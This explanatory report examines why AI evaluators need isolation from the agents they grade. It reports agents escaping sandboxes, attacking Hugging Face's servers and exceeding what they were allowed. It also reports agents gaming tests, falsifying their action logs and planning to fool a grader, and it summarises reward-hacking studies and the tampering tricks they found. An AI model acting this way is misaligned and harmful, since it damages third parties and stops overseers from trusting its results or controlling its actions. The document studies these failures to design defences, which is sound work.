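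OpenAI's run in October 2026 also tested whether a model could find flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), agents searched the part of the latest Linux kernel that users with few privileges can reach. They reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws on a stock desktop system with its standard protections on. Each attack would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw.

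ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* compares this with a run in July, in which GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such attacks for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. OpenAI concluded that, in the near future, a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched system should be assumed to have full control of it.

The figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model. TechRadar wrote in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that the report read like "guerilla marketing", but that the results should not be ignored. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks used a different flaw from the one assigned, and OpenAI then added an independent check. An agent in a strict sandbox can also reach less of the kernel than an ordinary desktop user can.

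A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a container, but it can fail too. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo and his colleagues escaped from Firecracker, Amazon's system for small virtual machines, and gained full control of the host. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as their main reasoning engine and spent under $700 on it, not counting the time of the people who directed the work. Yibelo had left out a protective layer that real deployments should have, and Amazon said its own services were unaffected.

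These tests show *g* rising for hosts with ordinary software, but they provide little evidence about *b* because no model was asked to break an enclave. The research on AMD's chips suggests that *b* has been high for anyone who knew of an unpublished flaw, but experienced specialists found those flaws. No one has measured whether a model could find such flaws alone.

### Smaller programs and separate machines

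Defenders can reduce the amount of code that has to be correct. In its October run, OpenAI searched about 2.8 million lines of the kernel and found roughly one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines. The comparison is crude because kernel code does much that an evaluator doesn't need to do, but at the same density a 300-line evaluator would have about a one in ten chance of containing such a flaw. Formally verifying a program that short is also realistic. If the evaluator runs in a protected virtual machine with a full operating system, a bug in that system could be as damaging as one in the evaluator, so engineers would have to strip the system down to the few functions the evaluator uses.

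Running the agent on a different machine would help more against the attacks in the table of host attacks, all of which start from the enclave's own server. An agent elsewhere would first have to break into that server over the network, which is harder than escaping from a container but possible. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that an attacker could exploit without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and Anthropic says Claude wrote a working attack. Linux developers released a fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October.

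A one-way link removes most of this exposure. One simple design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. The agent's work would enter the evaluator's machine through one such link, and the score would leave through another that leads only to the training program. The flaw Hackaday describes requires the two machines to exchange messages before they connect, which a one-way link prevents.

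The agent's work could still contain an attack on the evaluator, but the agent would see no error messages and could not explore the machine step by step. At most, it would learn the score. A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information, while a six-digit score can reveal about 20. Even single bits add up over a million attempts, so developers would still have to look for unusual patterns of failure.

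With such a machine in a locked room, the enclave matters less for keeping the agent out. It would still let outsiders verify which evaluator ran and give some protection against a dishonest employee. The drawbacks of this setup are that staff have to carry updates into the room by hand, and that an evaluator that needs constant feedback from people would be awkward to run.

### Finding the flaws first

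Makers of enclaves also invite outsiders to look for flaws. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes Google's engineers' five-month review in 2025 of the code that carries out TDX's main functions. They read the code by hand, wrote their own tools and used Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, and Intel had patched all five vulnerabilities by February 2026. Seven months later, DDRop broke TDX through a weakness in the memory hardware that no patch to this code could remove.

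A patch helps only if the evaluator's machine has it. For most SEV-SNP flaws, AMD publishes the minimum version number that a patched machine shows in its attestation, so a training program can refuse scores from machines with lower numbers. This check wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which extracted its key from a fully updated machine.

AI can also write fixes. OpenAI's system produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and people review each patch before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. When the ten-day project ended, 61 of the flaws had a fix in the main kernel, 43 had one in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. At least 545 had not reached any of these stages, although only OpenAI and the maintainers may have known about many of them.

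A finished evaluator can stay the same for months, unlike the kernel, which keeps growing and has to serve billions of users. The evaluator's developers can therefore use the best available model to search it for vulnerabilities before the agent sees it, fix what the model finds, and repeat until it finds nothing.

### Signs that defence is gaining

On 8 November 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him alongside data from Google's threat researchers, who found that attackers were exploiting more flaws as disclosures increased. ENTER.CO reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. More disclosures could improve or weaken security, because each one can lead to a repair but can also help attackers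 find the flaw.

The overlap between independent searches would be more informative. If one search finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and they have *m* in common, the total number is roughly *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose each search finds 500. If they share 400, the total is about 625, and about 25 remain undiscovered. If they share 50, the total is about 5,000, and more than 4,000 remain. Similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so the searches should use methods as different as possible.

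The cost of finding a new flaw should also rise as defenders remove the easy ones. That cost fell by more than half between OpenAI's July and October runs, but the model had also changed. Running the July model again on a repaired kernel would separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new model. If the July model finds far fewer flaws and the cost per flaw rises even with the newest model, repairs are outpacing improvements in attack.

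For enclaves, the delay in installing fixes matters as much as the number of flaws. Their security would be improving if owners routinely installed fixes before anyone could turn the published details into an attack, and if specialists kept searching SEV-SNP and TDX for a year or two without finding another way in from the host. For physical attacks, progress would be a server processor that checks that none of its protected memory has been replaced with an older copy.

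## Whether present agents go after their evaluators

How strong a barrier has to be depends on whether agents attack it. In the toy grids and simulated rooms described earlier, researchers deliberately put the means of tampering within the agent's reach. Agents doing realistic technical work have also interfered with their evaluators.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, builds tasks in software development and AI research and tries them on people and agents beforehand to make cheating hard. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that cheated anyway. According to METR, the models edited the tests or scoring code, or obtained the answer used to check their work, and often succeeded. When asked, they disavowed such strategies, so they seem to have understood what users wanted.

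Asking a model to behave may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a reward-hacking rate of 80% under an original prompt and 95% under one that asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. In a small sample, the increase could be due to chance, but the request didn't stop the behaviour.

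### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The agents were told that they could use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from a shared package service. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

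Two reports on what followed appeared on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30–40% of them, the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. One agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the flawed code's output. It had noticed other agents using the same package service, so it left a request for help there. Others found the request and answered, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

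OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but by the end of 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. About 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and agents broke into the company's servers the next day. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

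About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents had also broken out in an earlier run, on 26 June, when they gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, closed the route they had used and resumed testing the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, then exploited a second, previously unknown weakness in the same service. The service still connected every sandbox to the others and to the outside, so Zheng and colleagues would call the repair a patch rather than a boundary.

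### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. One confirmed the method by comparing its result with a real flag. The agents could have submitted these flags and finished.

The agents held back because they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also examine the record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. If so, the agents could have had perfect scores at any time by submitting the flags they already had.

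Instead, the agents built their plans around the second check. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already contained a flag it shouldn't have known, and they warned newcomers not to look. One agent, with a far larger budget than most, became the main coordinator and had hundreds of others work on ways to make a false success look genuine.

| What the agents considered or tried | Kind of interference | Would an enclave around the scorer stop it? | Result by 13 July |
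|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting a flag without using the specified flaw | Reward gaming | No | Would have earned full marks, as METR understands the set-up |
| Replacing the target program with an easier one | Input tampering | Only if the scorer also verified the target | Agents built easier versions, but METR saw none replace an original |
| Falsifying the record of their actions | Input tampering | No, if the record depends on a machine the agent controls | Small tests worked, but METR saw no changes to earlier entries |
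| Interfering with the grading itself | Wireheading, if it sets the result | Yes, if the enclave holds | METR saw no general method succeed |

OpenAI's scorer was not in an enclave, so the incident provides no evidence about whether an enclave would have withstood an attack. But agents looking for a false pass tried several routes, most of which an enclave alone would leave open.

The supposed check deterred the simplest form of cheating, but most of the agents had no honest way to pass, so they had little to lose by tampering. If they had known that nobody would examine their records, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have had false test results, but Hugging Face might have been spared. A real check would have posed the same problem, because the agents could not tell a real check from an imaginary one until they had found out how the scorer worked.

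### Experiments on the scorer

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could watch it directly. One agent realised that an agent could get round this by leaving a small program running in its sandbox that would report to the board when the scorer started. The agent that left the program would learn nothing, and it might lose its own score if the program malfunctioned.

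The first few reports were false alarms that agents had set off themselves. Some later ones came from the real scorer, and one on 11 July showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This could only have happened if part of the scoring ran inside the agent's sandbox. A grader on a separate machine, or in an enclave that received only the finished work, would have left nothing in the sandbox for such a program to observe.

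The agents recruited for these experiments mostly fit Cohen and colleagues' assumption that an agent will experiment when little reward is at risk. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and reminded poisoned agents that they had no score to lose. But Cohen and colleagues' agent learns from its own experiment, whereas on the board one agent could ruin its run and hundreds of others could use the result. Blocking communication between agents would therefore have helped protect the scorer, even though none of the messages touched it.

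Some agents weighed these risks explicitly. The agent that had proposed the reporting programs considered a bolder attempt to interfere with its own scoring. It was already more than 90% confident that its flag was correct, and it estimated that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20%, so it removed its program minutes before submitting. These estimates were guesses about a scorer it had misunderstood, but its reasoning had the same form as the decision rule for tampering, and the added risk of failure was enough to change what it did.

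### Cheating for answers or for the scorer's secrets

OpenAI gives a simpler account of the motive, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would contain clues. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026), METR and Redwood say that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

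METR's figures support its view, but less strongly than that statement suggests. An AI system examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could assign each agent several motives. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely. They also note that an agent might want records of earlier attempts for more than one reason.

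Developers need different defences for the two motives. Encrypting the answers or generating fresh ones would hinder an agent that wants to steal them, but not one that already has the answer and wants to know how the scorer will judge it. METR's explanation fits the timing better, because these agents could produce every flag by 9 July, two days before the main attack.

The reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show a false command or result. All were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both reports could be right if OpenAI keeps another log that the agents did not reach, or if it is referring only to attempts to change earlier entries, which METR also thinks failed.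 But METR believes a scorer checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like those METR examined. If so, some false entries would have reached the scorer.

### How much the investigators could see

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, and the team could see nearly all of that activity. The team also discovered then that agents had falsified parts of their records, which a report based on the first two visits would have missed.

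Nobody could read all the material in that time, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent gave a harmless description to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team spot-checked the model's work and caught several errors, but could not rule out other errors, or even deliberate deception by the model.

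OpenAI set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

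OpenAI's report covers a longer period and includes evidence from training that METR did not examine. But the company was investigating its own failure, and it gives little detail about how it obtained many of its figures. Forlini notes that it also left out the prompt the agents received. This matters because the prompt's warning about other approaches may have strengthened the agents' belief in a second check. The two reports are also not independent, since OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's findings in its own account.

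### What the agents wanted

The strongest evidence that the agents cared about the score is that they kept working after they had the flags the task asked for, because they expected the scorer to reject them. An agent that cared only about finding a real break-in would have no use for a faked one, and an agent that wanted to help its developers could have reported that the task was impossible.

The agents' behaviour also resembles what Højmark and colleagues found when they trained models on invented claims about a grader. The agents' belief about their grader was apparently also false, though nobody had invented it, and it shaped several days of work.

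Yet the incident doesn't settle the dispute about whether training makes agents want reward. Many of these agents tried to influence the reward signal, but Turner's test also requires a system to choose reward over the task, and an agent can't make that choice when its task is impossible.

Some of their behavior is also odd for agents that each want a high score of their own. They shared discoveries that did not clearly help with their own tasks, and the agents that left reporting programs behind could not benefit from the results. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to. It had already reasoned that its own chances were close to zero, so it may have thought it was giving up little, but that doesn't explain why it valued the other agents' success.

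OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to improvised channels. Whatever the cause, several of these agents worked for benefits that could come only after they had stopped running. This weakens the assumption behind a design like BoMAI that an agent will ignore anything that happens after its episode ends.

OpenAI's review of training suggests a different explanation for some of the behaviour, which is that training rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular date, but the website gave it no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the date and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common during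 one of the training runs that produced the research model.

An agent with that history might have learned to look for another way in whenever the intended one failed. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever preceded it, would explain this habit without assuming that the agent wanted the score. The habit explains the search for a way onto the internet better than it explains the work on the scorer. To explain the work on the scorer, training would also have had to reward fooling graders, or the agents would have had to treat the scorer as another obstacle in their environment.

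The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked account, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. According to METR, only three to six agents considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, and none did.

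Different instructions might have changed the agents' behavior considerably. OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If a fixed desire for a high score caused the break-ins, their rate shouldn't depend so heavily on the instructions. But the experiment counted break-ins, not attempts to deceive the scorer, so agents that stopped breaking in might still have faked their results.

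### Agents with solvable tasks

OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent's chance of joining the board could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it.

Neither report gives the share of agents with solvable tasks that tried to cheat, but a rough calculation is possible. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose it launched 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, and 93% of the 1,200 agents on the board had unsolved tasks. Then about 25% of the agents with unsolved tasks joined the board, compared with about 0.5% of those with solvable tasks. With 50,000 agents, the shares would be about 10% and 0.2%.

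These figures probably understate cheating, because an agent could cheat without joining the board. The part of the package service that held the messages also contained nearly 19 million other entries. In a random sample chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol, over 90% of those entries were related to cheating on hacking tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. One agent could have produced thousands of entries, so they don't show how many agents were involved. Agents that solved their tasks quickly also had less time to find the board, so it is unclear whether they would have joined with more time.

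METR found in 2025 that agents also cheat outside hacking benchmarks, and it notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. But a hacking test is an unusual setting because the agent's assigned task is to break into a computer. An agent asked to repair a program or summarise a document might be less likely to attack its own sandbox.

OpenAI knows which task and budget each agent received, so it could replace the rough calculation with real figures. It could count attempted cheating by task, including attempts by agents that never joined the board, to learn whether removing impossible tasks would eliminate most of the problem or only its most visible part. It could also run the same tasks with two sets of instructions, one describing a check on how the agent obtained its flag and the other stating that there was none, to measure how much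 of the effort came from the agents' belief in that check.

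## What isolation buys in training and in deployment

OpenAI was testing its agents in July 2026 rather than training them, so a false pass would have given the company a wrong result without changing the agents. During training, a false pass also makes an agent more likely to cheat again, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever behavior produced the score. A barrier around the evaluator prevents this reinforcement as long as the barrier holds, because attempts to cheat don't change the score.

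### Ten successes in a million episodes

Suppose a training run has a million episodes, and the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tampering successfully in each. The expected number of successes is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, and the chance of finishing the run without any is about 1 in 22,000. A barrier that makes tampering a hundred times less likely to succeed reduces the expected number to 0.1 and the chance of at least one success to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Over ten such runs, the chance of at least one success is still 63%.

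These figures assume that the chance stays the same throughout the run, whereas a rewarded success makes the next one more likely, by an amount that depends on the task. Developers train many language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If four attempts pass honestly, each pass gets a weight of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. If the task is impossible and one attempt passes by tampering, that attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6, so training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as each of the honest passes.

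One training update changes a large model only slightly, and the effect may fade if the agent doesn't tamper again soon. Undetected tampering can do more harm when developers train a new model on transcripts of an older model's successful work, as they often do. If a million episodes on very hard tasks produce 990 honest passes and 10 obtained by tampering, and the developer keeps every pass, 1% of the kept transcripts show tampering.

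In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026), models could either solve a mathematical puzzle or manipulate the program that tested their answers. When as little as 1% of the training transcripts contained cheating, models learned to cheat, and the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. The puzzle is far simpler than real work, but the result suggests that developers should measure false passes as a share of the successes they keep for training rather than of all episodes.

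Training behind a leaky barrier also reinforces the kinds of tampering that overseers are least likely to notice. Suppose an agent has a noisy method that its overseers notice 90% of the time and a quiet one that they notice 10% of the time. Unnoticed tampering earns 1 point and detected tampering loses 1. The noisy method then averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points and the quiet one averages +0.8, so training suppresses the first and reinforces the second. If the agent began with 100 attempts of each kind, its overseers would see about 100 alarms. If it later made 500 quiet attempts and no noisy ones, they would see about 50, and could conclude that tampering had halved when it had risen from 200 attempts to 500.

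After an alarm, developers can penalise the agent and can also stop the run, close the route the agent used, and return to a copy of the model saved before the first breach. To find that copy, they need a record of past scores that the agent could not alter.

### What rewarded cheating can teach

The harm may extend beyond the tasks on which an agent cheats. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers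 asked it to work on code for a safety project to help detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three remedies were more effective: preventing the cheating, which is the purpose of a barrier; making the safety training more varied; and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of cases. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from what the model took cheating to mean.

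The experiment doesn't show how often models would find such cheats on their own, because the researchers supplied the information. It also doesn't show that one rewarded success would be enough to change a model's wider behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. The average rose as models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. Models trained with the loopholes closed also scored lower than those that learned to cheat.

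Inoculation prompting worked here too. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the same permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The resulting models gave favourable answers about cheating, even when challenged. After they learned to cheat, their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. A model's answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect its behaviour.

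A 2026 replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), using openly available models, had less clear results. The models learned to cheat consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Rates of this misbehaviour were low on most tests other than the one about framing a colleague, and the error bars were fairly wide. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting also had no measurable benefit in that study.

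The effect therefore seems real but variable, and nobody can yet predict its size for a new model. This makes prevention more attractive, because a developer who prevents the cheating doesn't need to know how the model would have interpreted it.

However, isolation prevents only some cheating. Jose and Stastny's models could pass by making the test program exit before it checked anything, or by recognising each test input and returning the expected answer. Both tricks are part of the program that the agent submits, so neither requires access to the evaluator's files. An enclave that ran the submission and its tests together would sign the false result. A grader has to treat an unfinished test as a failure to stop the first trick, and use tests that the agent has not seen to stop the second.

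### How developers separate graders from agents

The simplest precaution is to grade after the agent has finished, as the coding system in "Train What You Deploy" does. Other systems leave the tests where the agent can edit them, then restore the originals before grading.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in late 2025 that its logs showed models editing test code, but that restoring the tests had defeated every edit. The logs covered 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in software libraries. Five models edited the test code on at least one task, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often, on eight.

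*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated audit of ten benchmarks, found that the same defence failed in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark restores the files on a list, but an agent could add a file outside that list and change the reported results. The auditing system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for such flaws and build a working exploit. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any task.

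The table groups the benchmarks by the main flaws Wang and colleagues identified. The last column gives an assessment of how much would change if the developers moved the grader to a separate machine and changed nothing else.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks | Would a separate machine help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench | Yes, if only the finished work crosses over |
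| Grader trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld | Only if the new machine produces the output itself and the submission can't alter it |
| Both of the above | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE | Partly, for the same reasons |
| Grader runs code hidden in the agent's submission | NetArena, AgentBench | No, because the attack travels with the submission |
| Agent can reach the answers, and the scoring is weak | MLE-Bench, WebArena | Only if the answers move too, and the weak scoring would remain |

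Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the repaired versions. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better designs to begin with, including stronger isolation and stricter rules for reading results. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on all four and to zero on two. Wang and colleagues describe the flaws in the other benchmarks as "design choices to be undone".

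SWE-bench Pro was among the four, even though the audit had listed shared environments as one of the benchmark's main flaws, so being listed with that flaw doesn't determine whether a benchmark can be repaired. The audit also measured what a determined attacker could do with full knowledge of the benchmark. Ordinary agents working on the same tasks would probably find far fewer of these exploits, although training gives them many more chances to find them.

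Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested defences against two ways an agent could cheat when building machine-learning models. The agent could edit the script that computed its score or read the held-out test data during training. In 120 scripted attacks per model for each arrangement, scoring with untouched code from outside the workspace stopped all tampering with the evaluator but none of the data theft. Blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks.

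Unscripted agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data. Outside scoring made every such attempt useless. The attempt rate calls for caution because it counts any edit to the evaluation script, including innocent ones. The researchers used two small language models, each in two kinds of agent, and the rate was exactly half for both models. This could mean that one kind of agent edited the script every time and the other never did. The finding about the defences is more useful because their effect doesn't depend on why an agent made the edit.

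### Gaming a grader that nobody can reach

On the SWE-bench tasks where o4-mini's edits to the tests failed, CAISI found that the model passed five by other means. It removed checks from the software it was supposed to repair, or added special cases that made the tests pass without fixing the fault. The grader was intact in every case, but it measured only whether the tests passed.

CAISI found the same problem in a hacking benchmark. Agents had to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but in some tasks the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o instead sent the server more data than it could handle. The grader ran outside the agent's reach and correctly reported that the server was down.

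More isolation would not have changed either result. A better grader might test the repaired software on new cases, or check which flaw brought the server down. Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write special cases for them, but they don't help if they omit something that matters to users.

Preventing tampering may even lead to more gaming. An agent that cannot pass honestly will receive no reward until it finds another way, and if the evaluator is well protected, the easiest way left may be to exploit a flaw in what it measures. Developers who strengthen the protection should therefore examine more of the highest-scoring work.

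### After training

Many deployed agents are not trying to maximise a score. When a user asks for a report or a repair, no program scores the result. If the developers have fixed the agent's weights (the parameters that training adjusted), a successful deception doesn't make later ones more likely, unless the agent keeps notes or the developers train on its transcripts. The agent can still cheat out of a habit that earlier training rewarded, and isolation doesn't remove that habit.

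An agent that keeps learning from its score while in use has the same incentive to tamper with that score as it had in training. If users generate 100,000 scored episodes a day and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of successful tampering, developers should expect about one success a day. Developers also have less control over the tasks, since users will sometimes request impossible ones. The barrier therefore has to hold for as long as the agent is in use, including against anything the agent has learned since its last test.

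An isolated evaluator is also useful when the agent's weights are fixed. For example, it can block changes it hasn't approved. Suppose a coding agent maintains a shop's payment software. The agent submits each change to the evaluator, which runs a set of tests. If the change passes, the evaluator signs the result along with a hash of the change. The payment server installs only changes that carry a valid signature. The agent can't approve its own work, and it can't have a harmless change approved and then install a different one, because the hashes would not match.

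A gate gives the agent a reason to seek approval, so weak tests and false inputs matter here as well. Repeated attempts are a particular problem. If the tests miss 5% of harmful changes, and the misses are independent, an agent that submits 20 versions of a harmful change has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the agent to three submissions before a person takes over reduces that chance to 14%.

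The evaluator can also keep a trustworthy record. In one common design, each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the developers regularly copy the latest hash to a machine the agent can't reach, they can detect later changes to any entry made before the copy. But the hashes don't establish whether an entry was true when it was written. In July 2026, some agents inserted false commands and results into their transcripts, and a chain of hashes would have preserved them. So the entries should come from the machine that carries out the commands instead of the sandbox where the agent works.

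Such a log helps when the evaluator is at fault. If the shop discovers in June that the tests have missed a certain error since March, engineers can use the log to find the changes that passed in those months and check them again.

Finally, isolation lets outsiders verify which test a developer ran and on which model, as in the Attestable Audits prototype. This works much better for fixed weights than for an agent that keeps learning, because the certificate contains a hash of the model and any update changes that hash. An agent that updated every hour would need 24 audits a day, or its users would have to accept a certificate for an earlier version.

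### What isolation costs

The extra computing power that isolation requires depends on how much of the work is grading. If grading takes 5% of a training run's computing power and protected hardware doubles that amount, the whole run needs 5% more. If a large reward model takes 30% and protection multiplies that by five, roughly the increase Schnabl and colleagues expected for GPUs with enclave support, the whole run needs 2.2 times as much.

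Separation without special hardware adds less overhead. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, running both defences added about 2% to the median time when the agent made no changes to its workspace. With active agents, outside scoring added 25–31%, partly because these agents triggered more evaluations.

For a whole laboratory, rebuilding systems may be most of the expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed the July incident. The company required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by models, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and separated risky work from the internet. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to the new systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring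 required additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

Isolation also slows the correction of a faulty evaluator. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 scores an hour and an engineer notices a flaw. If the engineer can edit the evaluator directly and fix it in an hour, the run produces another 10,000 flawed scores. If the change requires a review, a new measurement and an outside auditor's approval, and this takes three days, the run produces 720,000. Developers can avoid most of this harm by letting any engineer on duty halt the run, while still requiring a group to approve a new version of the evaluator. Halting also costs money, since expensive machines may stand idle for three days.

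Isolation can also create false confidence, which is harder to measure. In July 2026, the security company Irregular was testing OpenAI models on hacking exercises. According to OpenAI (2026), the exercises were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told they had none, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The model did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, because the isolation that everyone involved, including the model, was relying on was not in place.

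Confidence in one safeguard can also lead people to give up another. Suppose a barrier fails in 5% of cases and a monitor catches 90% of those failures, so failures go unnoticed in 0.5% of cases. If the developer improves the barrier until it fails in 1% of cases, then drops the monitor because it seems unnecessary, the rate of unnoticed failures doubles to 1%.

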